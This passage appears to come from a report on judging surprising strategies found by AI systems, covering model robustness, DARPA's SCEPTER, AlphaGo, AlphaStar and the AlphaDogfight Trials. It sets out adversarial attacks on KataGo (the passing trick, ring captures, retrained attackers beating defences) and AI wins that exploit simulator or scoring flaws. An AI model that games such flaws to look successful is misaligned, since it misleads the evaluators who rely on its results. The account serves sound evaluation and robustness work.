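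William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, extended this idea in 1981 to measurements, experiments and perception. We trust that a table is there partly because we can both see and touch it, and errors in sight are largely independent of errors in touch. He also warned that methods can look independent when they are not, which produces an illusion of robustness.

In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg broke the procedure into steps. The analyst first finds a result that many models share, then identifies the part of the models that produces it, and finally checks how far the result survives changes in other parts. In one of his examples, a range of predator-prey models share the result that a poison that kills both kinds of animal leaves the prey more abundant relative to the predators. This happens because predators reduce the number of prey while depending on them for food. Comparing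 models can't establish whether the fish in a real lake are related in that way, so someone who wants to apply the result there has to study the lake itself.

The same procedure works for the missile example. Hughes's equation and the version with random targets give different numbers of sunk ships, but in both, Blue's losses rise once the attack exceeds what the defenders can handle, because each ship can stop only a limited number of missiles. A strategist can therefore rely more on the general idea of overwhelming the defences than on any claim that 40 missiles would be enough.

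Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models may not be evidence about the world. If we know that one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But if all of them are false, as Levins admits, it is unclear why their agreement should make the result more likely. The models may agree only because they share a false assumption. Both missile models, for example, assume that Red knows where Blue's ships are. If Red's missiles fly towards empty sea, both models greatly overestimate Blue's losses, and their agreement makes the error look more credible.

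Levins replied that the models share a core, for which scientists should have separate evidence, and that only the simplifications around it vary. If the core leads to the same result with every possible simplification, then the core alone is enough for that result. This argument is valid, but it requires the analyst to have tried every relevant alternative, which nobody can do for a war. It also provides no evidence for the core itself.

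Orzack and Sober are right that agreement between models can't by itself show that a strategy would work. But an evaluator often has a narrower question, such as whether a win came from one simulator's treatment of radar, and Levins's method works best for testing a specific suspicion like this. If the strategy also wins in a second simulator that treats radar differently, that explanation becomes less likely, even if both simulators are wrong in other ways.

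### Fast models and trusted simulators

DARPA built this kind of check into its Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER). Detailed military simulations run too slowly for an AI to play millions of games in them. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes a plan in which AI programs search much simpler models for surprising strategies, and people then check a few of the best in detailed simulators that the military already trusts. DARPA gives search speeds of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 simulated agents.

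Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) describes three teams' approaches to the problem. Charles River Analytics combined machine learning with human rules of thumb. Parallax Advanced Research had military experts draw flowcharts of events and possible responses, and a retired Air Force sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems ran existing military simulations to produce data, which an AI used to build a simplified copy. BAE's Marco Pravia acknowledged that human experts would have to judge which details the copy could safely leave out.

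Checking a strategy in a detailed simulator can show that it works only because the fast model left something out. Suppose the fast model leaves out fuel, and the winning plan sends aircraft twice as far as they can fly. The plan will fail in a simulator that includes fuel limits.

Rerunning a plan in the original simulator is a much weaker check against errors in that simulator, especially with BAE's method. If the original simulation makes radars too poor at detecting low-flying missiles, the AI may learn the same error from its data. A plan that exploits the error would then win in both the fast copy and the original. Suppose a good plan passes the check eight times in ten, a plan that exploits an error in the copy alone passes one time in ten, and a plan that exploits an inherited error passes eight times in ten. If the three explanations start out equally likely, a pass lowers the probability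 of the second from 33 to 6 per cent. The other two rise to 47 per cent each, so the check does not help distinguish a good plan from one that exploits an inherited error.

For a related project, DARPA (2025) asked companies to build fast models that match the original simulation "with bounded error". This would be a useful guarantee if the bound held for every plan. If the fast model's score were always within 5 points of the original's, the plan it ranked first could be at most 10 points worse, in the original, than the best plan in the search. An average error of 5 points would guarantee much less, because a search can find the rare plans with large errors. Both measures compare the fast model with the original simulation, not with a real war.

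Little has been published about SCEPTER's results. Charles River Analytics received $4 million for the first phase and $9.9 million for the second. The company says its system played computer strategy games lasting more than a day, cut training time by a factor of 1,000 and produced plans that people could understand. It also mentions "statistically significant improvements" without giving their size. These results are about the search and don't show how many of the winning plans also won in a trusted military simulator.

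The Military & Aerospace Electronics article *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* describes SCEPTER as a three-year programme in two phases and dates BAE's first contract to September 2022. On that schedule, the programme would have finished around the end of 2025. As of December 2026, DARPA's description still treats the validation as future work, gives no results from it, and doesn't say whether the programme has ended. SCEPTER is therefore a good example of how to design a check, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that machine-made strategies pass it.

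In May 2026, DARPA invited proposals for a similar programme, *DISCORD*, to build an AI that generates tactics from detailed simulation and live sensor data. *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation*, in Intelligence Community News, reports that the programme will last 24 months. DISCORD is meant to produce a range of very different strategies instead of a single best one, which would help a commander if one plan relied on a bad assumption. But if all the strategies were vetted in the same simulator, one error in it could still undermine the whole set.

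*IFPV* (2026) tests generated plans in a simulation of movement, weapon ranges, random hits and damage, while a second model makes countermoves. This should catch plans that work only against a passive enemy, but it would not catch a flaw in the simulation that the opponent cannot exploit or avoid.

### Counting agreements

Counting how often a finding appears across several games can mislead. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it appeared. In practice, the system recorded the comments of senior experts rather than what happened in the games. The same experts attended one game after another, so a person with a favourite idea could make it look like a repeated result.

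Even counting events in the games can mislead. Rubel imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships, small US warships for coastal waters, are sunk. One is meant to find out how useful the ships are, so the umpires assess their defences carefully. The other is his game about command procedures, in which the umpires imposed losses themselves. A table of results would show heavy losses in both games, but only the first is evidence about the ships' vulnerability.

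The naval-affairs site CIMSEC has published a survey of twelve studies and wargames about Taiwan, divided by period. It marks each one red if China can secure its objectives, yellow if they remain contested and green if China cannot achieve them. The summary is convenient, and the division by period may help readers notice changes over time. But counting the colours would give all twelve equal weight, whatever their purposes, rules and sources.

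Averaging models helps less when they share errors. If twelve models have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, averaging all twelve reduces the error only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent models would. Even a thousand such models would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation for wargames about Taiwan, but many of them probably rely on similar public estimates of weapons and forces.

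A second model is a useful independent check only if it doesn't share the error that might explain the win in the first. Models built by different teams in different software can still share an error. If both teams took their figure for missile interceptions from the same manual, for example, the second model doesn't test whether that figure is right. The evaluator should trace the important numbers in each model to their sources and ask whether the teams copied each other's rules, used the same players or adjusted their models after seeing each other's results. Two models can share most of their assumptions and still provide a good test if they treat the suspected cause of the win differently.

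Rubel thinks games with different methods can still complement each other if analysts stop counting how often something happened. One game might reveal a flaw in the command arrangements for close air support, and another might reveal a shortage of the preferred weapons. Neither result confirms the other, but planners can investigate both.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. If Red's plan wins in one simulation and loses in another, the evaluator can change the simulations' assumptions one by one until the results match. In the missile example, the evaluator would find that the result depends on whether ships can avoid firing at the same missile, which a navy can test with its own crews. If every available model agrees, the evaluator can build a version without an assumption they all share, such as Red's knowledge of where Blue's ships are, and see whether the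 plan still works.

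## Surprising moves by superhuman game programs

Go and chess don't model anything, so their rules can't be wrong the way a wargame's can. When a strange move wins, the evaluator mainly has to decide whether it is good against the best reply or only against the opponent who faced it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

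### What the best reply would gain

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much it can lose to an opponent who plays the best reply. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how much more such an opponent wins, on average, than it would if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Perfect players choose each option a third of the time and break even. Suppose someone instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always answers with paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, gaining an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. No other reply gains more, so the first player's exploitability is 0.25.

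A strategy can beat a strong player without being strong itself. Always playing paper, for example, has an exploitability of 1, four times that of the player it beats, because an opponent who notices the pattern can play scissors and win every game.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers can only look for a strategy that beats the program and use that strategy's average winnings as a minimum for the program's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97 games out of 100, playing each colour equally often, gains an average of 0.94 points a game. The program's exploitability is then at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

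The informed-opponent test applies this idea to a single surprising win. The evaluator keeps the winning strategy fixed, tells an opponent exactly what it is, and gives that opponent time to prepare. If the opponent then wins, a good reply exists, and the original win depended on the original opponent not knowing it. If the opponent loses, the strategy may be sound, or the opponent may not have been good enough to find a reply that beats it.

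For board games, the best available informed opponent is usually a stronger program, but its evaluations may also be revised. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the version of AlphaGo that beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017 lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, a few months later. Evaluations have changed even for the 9-by-9 Go board, which has less than a quarter as many points as a full-sized one. In February 2026, an update to the KataGo opening books, which a strong Go program compiled for small boards, changed several 9-by-9 lines from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse.

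### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of the previous decade. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it closer to the edge. Google reported that, according to AlphaGo's data, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000.

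The post *what was so great about move 37* describes how the commentators first took the move for a misclick, then said they didn't understand it, then called it a known bad move, and finally accepted it. Fan Hui, a former European champion advising AlphaGo's developers, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with those AlphaGo had already played.

The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good. Most moves that humans almost never play are bad. AlphaGo's win isn't strong evidence that the move was good either, because a much stronger player can win after a mediocre move.

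Later programs provide better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis by KataGo, a program that other developers built and trained separately. KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same move. Its training gave it information that AlphaGo lacked in 2016, yet it still found no reply that made the move a mistake. However, KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo's successors did, so KataGo and AlphaGo could both misjudge the move in the same way.

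Google DeepMind calls move 37 pivotal and credits it with helping to win the game and overturning centuries of traditional wisdom. The KataGo review doesn't support "pivotal". A strong program's estimate of who is winning already assumes good moves from both sides, so in principle even the best move can only leave that estimate unchanged. To find out whether AlphaGo needed move 37, someone would have to replace it with an ordinary move and have strong programs finish the game many times from both positions.

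Professional practice has changed since 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, when such programs became public. That could be mere imitation, but *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites two studies in which Go players improved. In a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, players serving in the Korean army, without access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. In research by Choi and colleagues, the quality of Go players' decisions rose by about two percentage points in less than two years.

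These studies suggest that people can learn sound ideas from Go programs, but they examine the programs' play in general, not move 37 specifically. If the researchers used a program to judge the quality of people's play, merely imitating programs would also raise players' scores. The evidence that move 37 was good comes mainly from later analysis of the position.

### Lee's reply in the fourth game

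Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own. On move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's, and the program responded badly. Google gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and admirers call it "God's Touch".

Stronger programs rate Lee's wedge in game 4 less highly. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a player says a reply at L10 would probably have made the game much harder for Lee. In another thread, *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zer* (2018), participants discussed an analysis by the open-source program Leela Zero, and one regretted that the move was not the best in its part of the board.

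Move 78 was therefore an opponent exploit, but many strong opponents would have had the same weakness. One participant in the 2018 thread took the analysis to mean that Leela Zero also missed the reply at L10. Commentators at the time of the game suspected that AlphaGo's search had ignored the line because it seemed unlikely. Few of Lee's human rivals would have found a reply that only later programs find reliably.

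The wedge was also a sensible choice. If Lee was already losing against perfect play, no move could have beaten a perfect opponent, so he had good reason to play the move that AlphaGo was most likely to answer wrongly. Suppose a solid move would have won 5 per cent of the time against AlphaGo and the wedge 30 per cent. The wedge would then be the better decision, even though a stronger program would refute it. The forum player who named L10 doubted that Lee meant the wedge as a trick, and thought he was just playing the best move he could find.

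AlphaGo's model assigned equally low probabilities to moves 37 and 78. Only one of them seems to hold up against informed opponents, so an evaluator can infer very little about whether a move is sound from how strange it looks.

### Beating KataGo by passing

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to the network's internal settings. It trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

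The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, or without looking ahead. In that mode KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took only 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, far ahead by any normal view of the board, passed. The adversary also passed, and the game ended. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer count the score without judgement, an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary therefore scored its corner, while KataGo got nothing for a much larger area that contained a few of the adversary's doomed stones.

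Go players objected that this was a technicality. In human games, the players agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. By that count, KataGo had won easily. But KataGo's developers had trained it under the Tromp-Taylor rules and set it to use them, and it could have won by playing on and capturing the stray stones.

Both sides have a point, because they are judging different games. The win is an opponent exploit if computer Go is a game in its own right, but a rule exploit if computer Go is meant to represent the game people play, because the automatic count is then a simplification.

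The weakness was shallow in either case. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule that forbade it to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The change hardly affected KataGo's general strength. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news summary of the work, adds that someone who had never played Go before the project beat the adversary but could not beat KataGo by copying the adversary's moves.

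### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a different method. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills in the empty points next to it until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

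According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, an expert amateur on the team found that a human would easily see and avoid the trap. Apart from the trap, the adversary plays so badly that by move 9 of the game he analysed, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent.

Search is measured in visits, which are steps of looking ahead before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At that setting, the new adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against the version with the passing rule. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on good home equipment, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but even 58 per cent is remarkable against an opponent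 that loses to human amateurs.

The objection about scoring does not apply to these wins, because the adversary captures the ring and so wins under any ordinary way of counting. The researchers also checked that none of the wins came from the passing trick.

A flaw unique to KataGo does not explain the adversary's wins well either. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The adversary had learned to predict KataGo's moves and often mispredicted the other two programs' moves, which helps explain the low rates. But a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against programs this strong unless they share a weakness it can exploit.

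Human players provided the strongest evidence. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the project. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost certainly win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other people used the method against several programs, including FineArt.

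According to an interview by Lantz in *go lives*, FineArt wins around 90 per cent of casual games against professionals while giving them two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Yet players who would have almost no chance against it at ordinary Go can beat it if they know about the ring.

A person reproduced the wins against programs with different networks, which would probably have been impossible if the wins had depended on a scoring quirk or on one network's response to an exact sequence of moves. The verdict therefore changed from a rule exploit to a real weakness shared by the opponent and a whole family of similar programs. The strategy is still not an insight into how to play Go well, because an amateur can refute it by counting the empty points around the ring.

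Ratings don't reveal this kind of weakness. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero. But the formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a single rating for each player can't account for all three results.

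### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits, a result that, taken alone, would suggest the problem was solved.

Wang and colleagues, however, trained their adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried two other defences. The table gives the main results from both papers.

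| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
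| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The percentages do not form a trend, because each row has a different attacker and KataGo had far more time to look ahead in some rows. But in every row, a newly trained attacker could still win often.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the attacker. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat all the attackers it had met, if it could look ahead a little. They then trained a separate attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. This attacker found another kind of ring and won 81 per cent of its games.

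They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat the new version too, which suggests that the old design didn't cause the weakness. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against copies of itself may rarely meet a dangerous ring, because its opponent hasn't learned to exploit one.

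In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then can't take one back because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The attacker then rescues a group that had seemed dead. Although the win depends on that rule, this is also an opponent exploit, because most versions of Go have such a rule to prevent endless games, and KataGo's developers had trained it with the rule and given its network a signal that marks forbidden moves. The attack works less well than the ring attacks when KataGo looks further ahead.

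A human who learns about the ring attack can recognise a ring that is large, small or built around an unusual group. KataGo seems to have learned the particular rings in its training without learning the general danger. An evaluator who runs the informed-opponent test should therefore let the attacker adapt after the defender has prepared, because otherwise a defender who has memorised one reply will appear to understand the problem.

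The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how often an attacker would beat the KataGo of December 2026. They do suggest that training an attacker from scratch against the current version would be much more informative than replaying the old attacks, which earlier versions had already learned to beat.

### AlphaStar with slower hands

A program may also win because it can do things that its opponent physically can't. This is rarely a problem in Go, where players make one move at a time and have time to think, but it is a constant one in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Human players can see only part of the map in detail at any moment and can give only so many orders a minute.

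In January 2019, an early version of Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two leading professionals. TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019) points out that the program could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. The matches also used a single map and only one of the game's three races, which have different units and need different strategies. The wins could have come from good strategy, wider vision and faster control, or both.

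An evaluator can investigate this with a handicap test, which removes the suspected advantage and measures how much success remains. It is like the rule-removal test, but the evaluator restricts the player instead of changing the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a later AlphaStar that had to use a camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds, and could be slower when something unexpected happened because it decided in advance when to look again.

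This version played all three races anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 rated players in Europe. Rock Paper Shotgun's *we spoke to google about their ai* notes that it still couldn't beat the very best. Most of AlphaStar's skill evidently did not depend on inhuman speed or vision. But the two versions also differed in training, maps and opponents, so we can't tell from the results how much of the January success came from the advantages the developers later removed.

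Experiments on simpler versions of the program separate the effects better. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different speed limits, on one map and with one race, and rated each one. The agent with the normal limit was rated 1,540, and halving the permitted actions lowered the rating by only 4 points. At a quarter of the normal limit, the rating was 1,419, which would mean winning about one game in three against the normal agent. At a tenth, it was 1,145, or about one game in eleven.

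Raising the limit did not help. With no limit the rating was 1,392, perhaps because the agent spent its training perfecting fast control and learned fewer strategies. Each agent had trained under its own limit, so the experiment shows how well a program can adapt to a handicap. It did not test slowing down a finished agent without retraining it, which might hurt the agent more.

The camera restriction had a clearer effect. Agents trained only to imitate human players beat the game's strongest standard computer opponent 96 per cent of the time without it and 87 per cent with it. The experiment did not measure how the restriction affected the final AlphaStar.

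AlphaStar kept some advantages even in the restricted version. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that a computer's actions are hard to compare with a person's, because a computer can carry out very different actions precisely, one after another. AlphaStar could also select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a human can, though a professional player who reviewed its games didn't think it used this flexibility.

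Opponents in the public games didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it, so the games did not test it against informed opponents. Vinyals and colleagues say the ratings don't measure how well it would resist repeated attempts to exploit it.

AlphaStar's developers trained "exploiters" alongside the main agents to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole group. The main agents then had to play against these exploiters. Another experiment showed that ratings can hide such weaknesses. An agent trained by self-play alone was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also practised against a range of earlier versions. But the self-play agent had forgotten how to deal with some of its old opponents. Its win rate against the past version that troubled it most averaged only 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the other agent.

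### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a program's idea is sound, people should be able to learn it and use it in new positions. This transfer test doesn't require an explanation from the program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried it in chess with AlphaZero, a program that learned the game without human examples.

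The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern in its neural network that distinguished them as a possible concept. To check that a concept was useful, they showed examples of it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and saw whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. They also kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games more closely than games between human grandmasters.

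Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while another went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

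In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This weakened the defences around Black's king, though it looks like a wasted move. White could later give up the queen, the most valuable attacking piece, for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Schut and colleagues report that White would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Such an explanation is useful to an evaluator because anyone can check it by putting the pawn back.

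The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, which would raise their scores without any grasp of the concepts.

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because each change is a whole number of puzzles, and the pattern of gains and losses therefore implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if every concept counts equally. The average gain is probably still real, but much less certain than reported.

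A more serious limit is that the experiment counted a puzzle as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so it measured whether grandmasters could learn to agree with AlphaZero, not whether AlphaZero was right. If the same study used KataGo as the teacher and Go positions containing large rings of stones, good students would learn to overlook the danger to the rings, as KataGo does, and their scores would rise. AlphaZero is strong enough that its moves are a reasonable guide in most positions, but an independent chess program with time to look for refutations would be a better way to check the answers.

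### Games that stand for something else

Testing a plan against an opponent who knows it can't show whether the game's rules are false. In the marsh example, suppose the map wrongly lets Red's tanks cross at more points than Blue can guard. Blue may know the whole plan and still be unable to stop it in the game, so the plan passes the informed-opponent test even though real tanks would sink. A strategy that survives every reply is a good strategy in Go, but in a wargame it may only be exploiting an error in the map.

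Failing the test also matters less in war than in Go. Lee needed move 78 to work only once, and a military surprise that any prepared enemy could defeat may likewise be worth using if its first success does lasting damage. The evaluator should therefore ask how quickly the real enemy would learn the reply. An amateur can learn to avoid the ring attack in minutes, but KataGo's developers spent more than a year training the program to resist it, and new attackers could still win.

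A real enemy would also have less access to its opponent. Wang and colleagues' adversary could query a copy of KataGo without limit, but no army can play thousands of practice wars against the other side's commanders. If those commanders rely on a widely available program, however, an enemy could practise against that program. Pelrine won against a bot he had no special access to, which shows that an attack learned on one copy can work on others.

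Handicap tests apply fairly directly to military simulations. A program that controls every unit at once, or knows exactly where the enemy is, has the same sort of advantage as the January 2019 version of AlphaStar had. StarCraft's designers made the game for human players, so human speed was a natural standard for limiting the program. In a simulation of future drones, the limits would have to be based on real radio links, sensors and computers.

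Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, argues in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that move 37 was a sign that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. His claim is about the method of learning and search. The move itself has no meaning outside Go, and evidence that the method works in other fields has to come from results in those fields.

The KataGo results are most relevant to simulations in which AIs play both sides. If Red and Blue learn only by playing each other, they can share a blind spot, and a plan may win thousands of games because Blue never discovered a simple reply. Before trusting such a plan, the evaluator can freeze it and train a new Blue player solely to beat it. The successful attacks on KataGo give a rough idea of how much computing to allow. Apart from the passing trick, which took far less, they took between about 5 and 26 per cent of the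 computing used to train the version under attack. If the new Blue player still loses after a search on that scale, an easy reply is less likely to exist, though the plan may still depend on an error in the simulation.

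## Live trials and later wars as evidence

Replaying a game, however many times, won't reveal some of its errors. To find them, an evaluator needs evidence from a live trial with real equipment or from a war in which somebody fought in a similar way. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret, because safety rules change how people fight in live trials, and so much changes at once in a war that a tactic may succeed for reasons the game didn't include.

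### Five fights against an F-16 pilot

For DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, eight teams trained AI programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat using only its gun. The winning program came from Heron Systems, a firm of about 30 people. In the final contest, it fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. The program won all five fights.

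According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, Heron turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed head-on, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by the laboratory that built the simulation, calls these accurate frontal attacks the key to Heron's success.

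Five wins alone could have been luck, since a pilot with a 45 per cent chance of winning each fight would still lose all five about one time in 20. But Heron's program had also shot down other programs 213 times and lost only 16 times, so it was clearly very good at this game.

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, was less sure why the program won. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he suggests that it might have been relying on "some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered. To check this, an evaluator can ask whether a real F-16 could carry out the attack, whether the attack needed information that no aircraft has, and whether only safety rules kept Banger from doing the same.

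### The aircraft and the gun

The flying was probably fairly realistic. The simulation used a well-regarded model of how an F-16 moves, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the program did not pull more Gs than a real F-16 could. But the magazine's later article *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that, according to a DARPA manager, the simulations before the live flights at first lacked rules against overloading the airframe. If those simulations included the 2020 contest, some of the program's manoeuvres might have damaged a real aircraft.

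The gun was much less realistic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it in their account of Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. Nobody fired simulated shells. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. The damage per second was:

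(3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

This gives no damage at 3,000 feet and one unit per second at 500 feet. Suppose two aircraft close head-on at a combined 1,250 feet per second, or about 850 miles an hour. They cross the whole zone in two seconds. A program that keeps its aircraft's nose on the target throughout does one unit of damage, enough to destroy an aircraft that starts with one unit of health.

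Real shells scatter, and they take more than half a second to travel 2,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim at where the target will be. Leaving this out matters most for shots at an aircraft crossing in front and less for shots at one flying straight at the gun, so it doesn't discredit the head-on attack by itself. But a navy squadron commander who analysed the fights in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* considers the attack a low-probability shot. A pilot would have about three seconds to aim, fire and avoid a collision.

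The more serious omission is that Pope and colleagues don't mention collisions or debris. They mention only two ways to lose a fight: taking too much gun damage and flying below 1,000 feet. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who blows up an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. Under the scoring formula, 36 per cent of the damage in a full head-on pass comes from the last 500 feet of the zone, where wreckage would be most dangerous. An evaluator could apply the rule-removal test by making wreckage destroy any aircraft that flies through it, retraining the program, and seeing whether it still attacks head-on.

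### Information and safety rules

The simulation gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge was unrealistic. At 2,000 feet, the cone reaches only about 35 feet to either side of its centre line, so an error of that size in the opponent's position could turn a hit into a miss. This calls for a handicap test like the one AlphaStar's developers ran in StarCraft. An evaluator could add larger and larger errors to the data until the program stops winning, then compare those errors with the errors of real sensors.

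Individual fights were sensitive to small changes. Pope and colleagues found that two types of graphics processor gave answers that differed by about one part in a million, and that this sometimes turned a win into a loss. A single fight is therefore weak evidence of the program's skill. But this sensitivity doesn't mean the program would usually lose with realistic sensors, because rounding differences can help it as easily as hurt it.

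Training rules explain part of Banger's defeat. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a manual for student pilots, requires 500 feet of separation at all times and prohibits head-on gun attacks. The navy commander writes that most pilots therefore never develop the habit of shooting, or expecting a shot, when approaching an enemy head-on. Banger said the program was free of the limits that Air Force training had ingrained in him.

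To that extent the win was an opponent exploit, but it might also work in a real war, because real pilots have the same habits. An enemy willing to risk a collision could surprise them at least once.

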